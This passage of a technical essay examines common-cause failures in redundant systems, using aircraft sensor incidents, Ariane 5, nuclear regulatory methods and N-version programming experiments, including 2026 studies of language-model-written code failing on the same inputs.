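The operator could defer replacement because the aircraft had two levels of message. The first failure in a group of parts produced only a maintenance message, which staff could read on a terminal on the ground. A second failure in the same group produced a status message in the cockpit, and the operator then had three days to replace the unit. Boeing told the investigators that operators who removed a unit after only a maintenance message did so "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". Some operators replaced the unit at once to avoid disruption later, while others waited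 for the status message.

This policy was reasonable if the unit reliably excluded failed parts, since five good accelerometers were more than it needed. But the message did not show how much redundancy had been lost. When a processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005, the message already produced by the accelerometer failure did not change, so staff would have seen the same code for three failed parts as for one.

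Johnson and Holloway argue in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that fault-tolerant software can hide failures from crews and maintenance staff until the system can't cope with the next one. The crew's experience supports this. Boeing had given them no checklist for unreliable airspeed, although its other aircraft had one, because the unit's redundancy was supposed to prevent the problem. The argument fits maintenance less well, because anyone who read the log could have seen that accelerometer 5 had failed. The latent fault was the software error, and the log would not have shown that the accelerometer was no longer isolated.

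A secondary unit with its own four accelerometers also limited the harm. The primary flight computer compared the two units' measurements and used a middle value for some of them, which reduced the initial pitching and, in the ATSB's judgement, prevented a more severe upset. Engineers had judged this middle-value function unnecessary because analysis during development indicated that the reference unit could not produce such false outputs, but Boeing kept it. The rules had also allowed aircraft to depart with the secondary unit out of service. Eight days after the upset, Boeing advised airlines against such departures.

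The pilots' pitch and roll displays remained correct too, though the crew didn't know which instruments to trust. Air traffic control helped by confirming the aircraft's altitude and ground speed.

The manufacturer's records contained four other cases of two accelerometers failing in a unit of this type. None had led to reports of false output, because those accelerometers had not failed with similarly high readings. The upset required one accelerometer to fail with a high reading, then a restart, then a second accelerometer failure. Certification tests had covered the software's functions but not that sequence.

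Every version of the software had contained the error. In one early version, other functions happened to suppress it, until a revision in 1998 exposed it again. Four weeks after the upset, the FAA ordered airlines to reinstall the early version as an immediate remedy. The manufacturer then wrote a corrected version and tested it by making several parts fail, switching the power off and on, and checking every output.

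## Why comparing channels misses shared faults

If two sensors measure the same quantity and their readings differ, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the true value. Comparing redundant channels therefore reveals independent failures that might otherwise have stayed hidden until the next proof test. In the 2005 Boeing 777 upset, comparison limited the harm because the secondary unit did not have the primary unit's fault.

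But a shared cause can make several channels wrong in the same way, so their readings agree and comparison finds nothing. In the earlier pair of 1-in-1,000 channels with a β of 5%, shared causes account for 50 of the roughly 51 joint failures per million demands. If shared failures always produce matching outputs, comparison misses all 50. It can still detect the 95% of each channel's failures that are independent, but the second channel would have covered those anyway.

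### The cases for two and three channels

| What is wrong | Two channels | Three channels with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | They disagree, but either could be the wrong one | The two correct channels outvote the wrong one |
| Two channels, differently | They disagree, and neither is right | All three disagree, so there is no majority |
| Two channels, alike | They agree on a wrong value | The two wrong channels outvote the correct one |
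| All three, alike | Does not apply | They agree on a wrong value |

With two channels, the designer must also decide how large a difference counts as disagreement. The Boeing 737 has two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. According to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, the pilots see a warning only when the two readings differ by more than 10° for at least ten seconds. A tighter limit would catch smaller errors but cause more false alarms, because healthy sensors rarely read exactly the same.

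When three sensor readings all differ, some systems use the middle one. If the true value is 2°, this gives the correct value for readings of 0°, 2° and 5°, but not for 2°, 4° and 7°, because both faulty sensors err in the same direction.

When channels have only two possible outputs, any two that are wrong will agree. If two of three gas detectors wrongly report that there is no gas, they outvote the third, even if they failed for unrelated reasons. The same is true of language models voting on a yes-or-no question. Equipment also tends to fail towards particular values, as at Forsmark, where the instruments in both dead trains read zero.

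Wrong readings that differ at first can later become similar. *AD 2012-0271* (2012), a European Aviation Safety Agency directive, describes this problem with airspeed on an Airbus. If two wrong airspeeds become similar, the flight guidance computers let the crew re-engage the autopilot, which may then pitch the aircraft abruptly. The remedy for one version of the A330 was new software that keeps the autopilot off while the airspeed is unreliable.

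The majority is usually right, but how often depends on how often channels fail together. Suppose each of three channels gives a wrong reading by itself on 1,000 demands in a million, and each pair gives the same wrong reading on 10. One channel then disagrees with the other two on 3,030 demands, and on 30 of those, or about 1%, the outvoted channel is correct. That share is an average over all conditions, and it could be much higher in weather that can freeze several sensors at once.

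### The Airbus A321 near Bilbao, 5 November 2014

A Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board lost about 4,000 feet in roughly a minute because two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at similar values, according to an interim report by the German accident investigator (BFU, 2015).

Each sensor has a heated vane that turns to line up with the airflow. The flight computers use the readings to prevent a stall, which happens when the angle of attack is too large. If the angle exceeds a threshold while the pilots are flying by hand, the computers lower the nose. The threshold falls as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) increases.

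The aircraft left Bilbao in rain at 07:48. About eight minutes later, as it approached 19,500 feet with an outside temperature of −35°C, the first sensor stuck at 4.2°. The second stuck at 4.6° about a minute later, while the third kept working.

The computers compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any that was too far from it. As long as the first two passed this check, the computers used only those two to control the aircraft, so the correct third reading did not affect the controls.

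Nothing happened at first, because the frozen values were still below the threshold. As the aircraft gained speed, the threshold fell toward them. The captain noticed that the protection band on the airspeed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate, a sensible response to an apparently low speed, but the higher speed lowered the threshold further.

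At 08:03:52 the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. The threshold was then 4.2°, and the computers were using an angle of about 4.5°, so the protection activated at once. With the autopilot on, it would not have activated until the angle was a full degree above the threshold. The nose went down, but the frozen readings did not fall, so the computers kept responding as if the angle were too large.

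Over 15 seconds, the co-pilot pulled the sidestick back as far as three-quarters of its travel. The nose still dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, down from just under 31,000.

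The computers rejected sensor 3's data at 08:04:54, about a minute after the dive began, so the rejection didn't cause the dive. But it misled people about the fault, because the maintenance system then displayed a failure message for sensor 3, the only sensor that worked.

When two sensors agree on a wrong value, comparing each sensor with the average almost always makes the correct one look faulty. Suppose the true angle is 1°, and two sensors are frozen at 4.2° and 4.6° while the third correctly reads 1°. The average is about 3.3°, so the frozen sensors are 0.9° and 1.3° away from it and the correct one is 2.3° away. The correct sensor will therefore be the first to exceed any limit on distance from the average.

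### Recovery and changes

The captain had to hold the stick back by more than half its travel to keep the aircraft level. The crew checked the airspeed against the handbook's figures for pitch and engine power and found it correct, but the handbook had no procedure for their situation. They exchanged messages with the airline's technicians, who suggested looking at the three angle-of-attack values and, if necessary, switching off the third air data unit. The crew switched the unit off at 08:36, saw no change and switched it back on.

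At 08:52 the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. Seven minutes later the crew switched off the second air data unit. The computers had already rejected the third, so they had only one source left and changed to a control mode without the angle-of-attack protection. The captain could stop pulling after about 54 minutes, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely at 09:49.

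A month later, Airbus published a procedure for this situation, and EASA made it mandatory the next day. Pilots were to switch off two of the three air data units. They did not have to work out which sensor was right, because losing any two units disables the protection. This mattered because Airbus warned that even pulling the stick all the way back might not stop the descent.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) records the longer-term changes. Investigators had found that certain makes of sensor seemed more vulnerable to bad weather than the newest Thales model. Airlines whose aircraft had the same make of sensor as the A321 had to fit the Thales model in the captain's and first officer's positions, but could keep one type of the old sensor in the standby position. This should make freezing less likely, but it gives little protection against a shared fault in the new model,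 because the captain's and first officer's sensors still have the same design and can still outvote the third.

Shared faults in such sensors were not new. EASA's *AD 2011-0203* (2011) had ordered the replacement of suspect units of an earlier Thales model because oil residue inside could thicken in the cold and slow several vanes at once. The next year, all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 stuck during a climb, so there was no correct reading to compare with the others. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) names cone-shaped plates fitted to the sensors as a suspected contributor. EASA had required similar plates on the A320 family and withdrew that requirement after the incident.

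Frozen sensors can also have the opposite effect. In November 2008 an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the French investigation, explains that staff had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, probably without masking the sensors properly. Water froze inside two of them and fixed them at 4.2° and 3.7°, normal values for cruising. The crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check that the stall protection worked. It never activated, because the frozen readings stayed low while the real angle of attack rose. The third sensor triggered a stall warning, but the crew lost control.

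Similar frozen values were therefore too high for the fast A321 and too low for the slow A320, so moving the protection's threshold up or down could not have solved both problems.

### What one failure implies about the other channels

When diagnostics or a test find one channel broken, the chance that the others are broken too goes up. Suppose each channel in a pair has a 1% chance of having failed, and β is 5%. Out of 1,000 cases in which the first channel has failed, a shared cause has disabled both in 50. In the other 950, the second channel has failed for its own reasons in about 9. The chance that the second has failed is therefore 59 in 1,000, or about 6%, compared with 1% before anyone knew about the first. The formula is:

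P(second failed, given first failed) ≈ β + (1 − β)²Q

The relative increase is larger for more reliable channels. If each has a 0.1% chance of having failed, finding one broken raises the chance that the other has failed to about 5.1%, which is 51 times as high.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies this reasoning when it judges how serious a plant operator's mistake was, using the method in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure in the Significance Determination Process* (NRC, 2018). After one component in a redundant group fails because of such a mistake, the analyst calculates the chance that the others would have failed too. For a pair, the formula is α₁Q + α₂, where α₂ is the fraction of failure events that disable both components. If α₂ is 5%, the result is again about 6%. If α₂ is 0.83%, the earlier estimate for pairs of American diesel generators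 that fail to start, the chance rises from 1% to only about 1.8%.

Plant operators dislike two features of the method. The NRC defines the shared cause broadly, as the faulty process behind the failure rather than the part that broke, and it gives no credit for tests showing that the other components worked.

In one of its examples, a diesel generator did not start in a monthly test because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel system. Workers had painted it just after the previous test, and it was luck that a routine test discovered the fault. They had not recently painted the other generator, so the operator could argue that the failure was independent. The NRC answers that the plant had not checked that the generator still worked after maintenance, and that the same omission could have disabled the other one, through paint or something else.

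In another example, an oil leak stopped a diesel generator 25 minutes into a test. A year earlier, staff had replaced a strainer and left its plastic shipping plug in place because nobody had ordered the metal cap. The other four generators had metal caps. The NRC again treated the cause as shared, because the weakness in ordering and inspecting parts applied to all five.

### Does this penalise independent failures?

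Plant operators have worked hard to try to show that particular failures were independent, because this often has a large effect on the NRC's verdict. They think the method counts against them a second failure that could not have happened the way the first did.

The NRC replies that its analysts count the failures that occurred but treat successes as partly a matter of chance. If they gave full credit for everything that worked, every event that stopped short of core damage would have a risk of zero. The NRC argues that leaving the probability of a common-cause failure at its ordinary value would always underestimate the effect of the mistake.

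This is a good reason to count more than what happened on the day, but it doesn't show that the number is right for a given mistake. Ordinary alpha factors do not separate failures by cause, so the result can be too high or too low, as the NRC concedes. The calculation can also miss part of the risk because it covers only the group where the failure occurred, while a bad maintenance process may affect pumps and valves as well as generators. The NRC allows exceptions, for instance if the components differ so much that they can't share the cause, but expects them to be extremely rare.

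In *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that makes risk software for nuclear plants, prefer to let the analyst choose among three settings. In the example pair, the chance that the second channel has failed would be 1% if the analyst judges the first failure independent, 6% if the cause might be shared, and 100% if the analyst assumes the cause disabled both channels. They argue that an investigation after the event should usually show which setting fits, and that 6% may be far too cautious if the cause is known. Their software for monitoring risk during operation returns to the lowest setting once the other channels have passed tests.

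The disagreement is partly about what the number is for. Someone deciding whether to keep a reactor running tonight needs to know whether the second generator works, and testing it gives strong evidence. A regulator judging a maintenance process wants to know how badly it could have turned out, for which one successful test is much weaker evidence.

Even for tonight's decision, passing a test shows only that no shared cause has already disabled the second channel. In a third NRC example, a rubber coupling between a diesel engine and its generator cracked and caused severe vibration. Inspectors found similar cracks in the plant's other generators and declared one of those inoperable too. A generator with smaller cracks could have passed a short test and failed later.

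### Checks that do not depend on agreement

A computer can check whether a reading is physically plausible instead of comparing it with another copy of the sensor. For example, an aircraft's lift depends on its airspeed and angle of attack, and an accelerometer measures the load factor, which is lift divided by weight. If a pilot pulls up at constant speed and the load factor rises by 20%, the angle of attack, measured from the angle at which the wing produces no lift, must also rise by about 20%. If the vane that measures the angle of attack is frozen, its reading won't change, so the computer can detect the fault.

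After the A321 incident and others like it, Airbus developed software to detect blocked sensors. The FAA (2019) required it on all A320-family aircraft, about 1,250 of them in the United States. Rocket3837 and Fursty Ferret (2023), in the pilots' forum thread *A320 AOA*, say it checks each sensor against the load factor. If that informal account is correct, the computers can reject two sensors that agree, but doing so loses the stall protection.

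Such a check is less likely to catch a fault in steady flight, where a vane that froze at the correct angle still gives a believable reading. It also may not show which quantity is wrong. In another forum discussion, between PBL, BOAC and NigelOnDraft (2010), one pilot pointed out that an error in either angle of attack or airspeed could cause a mismatch between them. The software's designers also have to anticipate the ways a sensor can stick. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0246R1* (2018) reports that the first improved software for the A330 still missed some blockages, so airlines had to install a second version.

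A monitor can also disable healthy equipment, and if every channel runs the same monitor, it can disable them all at once. According to EASA's *AD 2025-0208* (2025), a check on rudder commands tripped without good reason in all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus at touchdown. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew stopped it with manual braking.

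The A321's crew checked their airspeed using a different measuring principle, by comparing it with the figures for pitch and power. Engine power and the aircraft's attitude don't depend on the airspeed probes, so the agreement was good evidence that the airspeed was right. The crew still could not tell from it which angle-of-attack sensors had frozen. Fitting a standby sensor from another manufacturer is a weaker safeguard, because both makes use a vane in the same cold, wet air.

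A system could instead estimate the angle of attack from airspeed and motion sensors. But if that estimate has one vote against two vanes, two frozen vanes will outvote it, as happened to the A321's third sensor. The estimate is useful only if it can trigger an alarm or block an action by itself. Its own errors then cause false alarms, and because an estimate is usually less accurate than a direct measurement, the designer has to allow a wider margin for disagreement, within which real faults can go undetected. The estimate may also depend on airspeed probes that the same ice has blocked.

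Staff or automatic equipment can inject a test signal into a channel and check the output. The correct output is known in advance, so the test works even if every channel has the same fault. Injected signals can also test the comparison between channels, because giving one channel a different input should trigger an alarm.

The test covers only the path after the point where the signal enters, which is why the gas detector passed with blocked ports. A test may also miss a fault that appears only under certain conditions. EASA requires repeated tests of the heating in one older model of angle-of-attack sensor, but a working heater does not prove that the vane will turn freely at −35°C. After the A321 incident, the manufacturer examined all three sensors with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect to explain the blockage, but if ice was the cause, it had melted long before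 the examination.

A test can also miss permanent damage. In February 2018 a Transavia Boeing 737 had unreliable air data on a ferry flight. FlightGlobal's *Latent flaw missed in Transavia 737 angle-of-attack sensor* reports that an overnight check did not find the fault, and the problem returned on the next flight. That flight carried 173 passengers, according to the French investigator, the BEA (2020). A later examination, described in AeroInside's *Transavia France B738 at Paris on Feb 8th 2018*, found damaged gears inside the sensor and a shaft jammed at room temperature.

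## Whether separately written software fails independently

A software fault is a systematic fault, so every copy of the program has it. Redundant channels usually receive almost the same inputs at the same moment, so an input that triggers the fault in one channel tends to trigger it in all of them.

An obvious remedy is to have different teams write the program separately. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether such versions fail independently, and in 2026 two groups ran the test on programs written by AI models.

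### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, carried two inertial reference units to measure its motion. One fed the flight computer while the other ran alongside as a backup. Both used the same hardware and software. In its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss of the rocket to that software.

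The units ran a routine that aligned their instruments before lift-off. On the older Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 kept this feature but didn't need it. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 4 never came near that limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster.

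About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The flight computer had no working unit to switch to, and it treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself.

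The programmers had examined seven conversions of this kind. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the processor. The specification also required a unit to shut down after any such error. Shutting down makes sense if the processor has broken, because the other unit is probably healthy, but a software error is probably in both. The board criticised this habit of designing only for random hardware failures. The alignment routine no longer had any purpose in flight, so both units could have ignored the error and continued to supply good data.

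Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory. They were identical, so such a test on either one would have exposed the fault in both.

### The A320 action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The suspected cause was the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll. Each aircraft has two. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the drop lasted four or five seconds and probably happened while control was switching between ELACs.

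Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. According to Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), only the ELAC B computer running software standard L104 was vulnerable. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Before the next flight, airlines had to return both computers to the previous standard, L103+.

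FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The FAA estimated that about 550 of them were on the US register. All the affected aircraft were exposed because they ran the same software, but this also made the repair quick. Airbus allowed three hours of work per aircraft, and fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting by 1 December.

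A bit flip is a random hardware event that normally affects one computer. But the computers shared a weakness in the software that was supposed to contain the damage. Nothing in the published evidence indicates that both ELACs malfunctioned in the JetBlue incident, so on that evidence it was not a common-cause failure. It showed that one bit flip could defeat the aircraft's redundancy, and every aircraft with L104 had the same vulnerability.

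Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners protect themselves against bit flips mainly by having other channels outvote the corrupted one. Software can add a second layer of protection. The Airbus A380's landing gear software, which Daniels helped to write, kept three copies of every critical value and restored any copy that disagreed with the other two. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channel did not cross-check and that had too little protection in the software, but calls this a guess.

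The source of the radiation matters for redundancy because a solar storm raises the rate of upsets in every aircraft exposed to it, whereas cosmic rays strike computers here and there. A storm therefore increases the chance of upsets in both of an aircraft's computers within a short time. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an analysis by a Belgian space-weather centre, finds that no solar proton event was under way on 30 October and describes a cosmic ray as more likely. On 11 November, before anyone had corrected the software, a storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level.

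Investigators have not yet determined the cause. The NTSB released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The report cites Airbus's concern about the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor but does not identify a mechanism. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft and allows later standards as well as L103+.

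### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a system of three mediocre programs could be much more reliable than any one of them.

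Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) why this is unlikely even if the teams work in complete isolation. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's version fails on input x, so that θ measures how difficult the input is. Two isolated teams both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system meets, with E standing for the average, gives:

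P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(two versions both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step follows because variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. Variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so two versions fail together more often than independent versions would whenever some inputs are harder than others.

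Suppose two versions of a program each have a 10% chance of failing on the hardest 1% of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or 1,000 in a million inputs. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 100 in a million, which is 100 times the 1 in a million expected if they failed independently. If one version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other fails with probability 10% instead of 0.1%. For this pair, the effect is the same as a beta factor of 10%.

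Keeping the teams in this example apart cannot remove the effect, because it comes from the problem they all face, not from copying each other's work or reading the same misleading textbook.

Voting helps more when most teams get the difficult inputs right. The table shows failures per million inputs for three cases. In each case, a single version fails 1,000 times per million inputs.

| Versions voting | Independent failures | 1 input in 100 defeats 10% of versions | 1 input in 600 defeats 60% of versions |
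|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 280 | 1,080 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 86 | 1,138 |

In the middle case, voting works much less well than it would if the versions failed independently, but each added pair of versions still cuts failures by more than two-thirds. In the last case, most teams make the mistake, so adding versions makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

### Forcing the versions to differ

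Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams work in the same way. In *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller considered two teams that have to use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, which can be zero or negative, replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two versions can fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. Suppose again that each method has trouble with 1% of inputs and fails on 10% of those.

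| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Both fail, per million inputs |
|---|---|
| All of A's hard inputs are also hard for B | 100 |
| Half of them | 50 |
| 1 in 100, as chance would produce | 1 |
| None | 0 |

The designer therefore needs to find methods that have trouble with different inputs. For example, one program could calculate an angle with an inverse cosine, which loses precision when the angle is close to 180°, while another could use a vector product that doesn't have this problem. If both programs used the same inverse-cosine calculation, they would lose precision on the same inputs even if they were written in different programming languages.

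The result gives designers a good reason to use different methods, but they cannot use it to predict the covariance, so it does not give them a number to put into a safety calculation.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the specification of the Launch Interceptor Program, a problem that NASA had used in earlier software research. The program receives radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It evaluates 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and combines them through a table of logical rules. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no outputs and counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

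The students wrote in Pascal and did not discuss the work with each other. They received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected if programs with those failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

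Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later traced the failures to their causes in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990). A few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry, caused most of the joint failures. They concluded that small changes in working conditions, such as giving the teams different programming languages, would probably not have helped much.

### The dispute

Avižienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles objected that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming as the UCLA group defined it. They held that the method required a disciplined development process and more thorough testing than the students' programs had received, so the joint failures might have resulted from poor practice.

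The complaint about testing is partly justified. Four of the programs failed on more than 1 input in 1,000, and a few thousand tests would very probably have exposed all four. But better practice removes faults without making the remaining difficult inputs equally difficult, and Eckhardt and Lee's result requires only that some inputs be more difficult than others. Anyone who multiplies the versions' failure probabilities has to show that the failures are independent, and a careful development process doesn't show that.

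In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested and rejected a single assumption. They had concluded only that the technique might be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggested, not that it was useless.

Their own counts support this. Averaged over every possible group of three programs, a majority vote failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single program. Voting made failure about 19 times less likely. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million. Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that such gains could still make several versions worthwhile.

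### The repetition with coding agents

The cost of employing several teams was another obstacle to N-version programming, and AI has largely removed it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing, running and correcting programs. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Each agent received the original specification and the 15 examples.

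Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers. The 48 accepted versions then ran on a million random inputs, and a separately tested reference program supplied the correct outputs.

| | Knight and Leveson, 1986 | Ron and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
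| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Mean failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Mean failures of a three-version vote | 37 | 131 |

(Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 versions failed at least once, but the original table of results shows 21.)

The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but voting improved them by a factor of only about 3 instead of 19, mainly because many versions made the same mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. These versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger when the points are almost in a line. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1)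 fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5, so a program with this mistake can report that the points don't fit when they do.

The published counts match a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three would then fail on all 419 if it included at least two of the 18, as 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups do. Ron and colleagues found that 5,452 groups failed at least once and that none failed more than 419 times. About two-thirds of the groups never failed and nearly all the rest failed about 419 times, so hardly any group failed close to the mean of 131 times.

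Using different languages or agents did not prevent the shared mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson had expected that different languages would not. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of failing versions written in different languages, and 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs from different agent systems, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system.

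Comparing the 429 joint failures with the 115 expected by chance understates the dependence. Each input counts once, whether two versions fail on it or 18, and the worst version, with more than 10,000 failures, raises the expected number. Among the 13 Pascal versions, there were 419 joint failures, where independence predicts fewer than 3.

The worst version also accounts for much of the apparent gain from voting, because it contributes more than half of the mean of 387 failures. The other 47 versions average 173 failures, and if the pattern of shared failures is as described, three-version votes among them would average about 123, a reduction of less than a third. The worst version failed on about 1% of inputs, so it had roughly a 12% chance of passing the 200 acceptance tests. With 1,000 tests, it would almost certainly have been rejected.

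Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Their data support its use as protection against an occasional very bad program, but provide much less evidence about whether it protects against mistakes that more than a third of the versions share.

The versions may be more useful for finding faults than for masking them by majority vote. Most of them handled the 419 inputs correctly, so running several side by side during development would have produced disagreements that led engineers to the circle mistake, which they could then have corrected in every version. Ron and colleagues suggest a related use, finding unclear parts of a specification from shared failures. They attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller problem they found with angles and rounding, but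 it fits the circle mistake less well, because a requirement that three points fit inside a circle is clear, though easy to get wrong.

The experiment covers one specification and one program per combination, so another run could produce different counts. The models' training data may also have included discussions of this well-known problem.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

A second study depends less on a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for language models. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem,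 including inputs at the limits of what each problem allowed.

In 66% of pairs, the two programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would produce. For the tests at the limits, the share was 72%. Chance here means that failures are spread evenly over the tests, but some tests are harder than others. Part of the excess is therefore the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, although the shared failures are still real.

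Nogueira and colleagues measured reliability as the share of cases in which a program, or a majority vote, passed every test for a problem. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. They compared each gain with the gain expected if the versions failed independently.

| Versions in the vote | Share of the independent gain, three versions | Share of the independent gain, five versions |
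|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different styles | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly helped. Five-version votes that combined GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69% of the gain that independent failures would give. But voting made one pair of weak models less reliable, as in the example where most versions get the hard inputs wrong.

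No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. When a weaker model is added to a strong one, its extra mistakes can outweigh the benefit of its differences.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most shared the same fault. They relied on the overall dimensions of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. Programs that fail different tests may therefore share a fault, and a larger set of tests might show more overlap.

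The study left out the largest frontier models, partly because of cost. Stronger models had more distinctive failures, so the failures of newer models might overlap less with those of other models. But failures still overlapped heavily among programs from the same model, even when that model was strong, which matters to anyone who plans to use one excellent model several times.

### Useful without being independent

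Separately written versions can be useful even if they do not fail independently. An engineer who wants fewer failures needs to know whether three versions work better than alternatives that cost the same, such as one version from the best model with much more testing. For the students' programs, a factor of 19 was a substantial gain. For the contest problems, choosing the strongest model worked at least as well as any vote.

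An engineer who has to state a failure probability can't just multiply those of the individual versions. For the students' programs, that would have predicted a vote more than 30 times as reliable as it was. No standard correction is possible, because the size of the error depends on how many versions happen to share a mistake. In the agents' experiment, two groups of three versions could look equally diverse even though one never failed and the other failed 419 times.

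Both 2026 studies are pessimistic in counting a vote as failed whenever most versions are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. In that case a real voter would find no majority and could raise an alarm or put the system into a safe state, if one exists. This helps little with the circle mistake, because versions with the same faulty formula are likely to agree.

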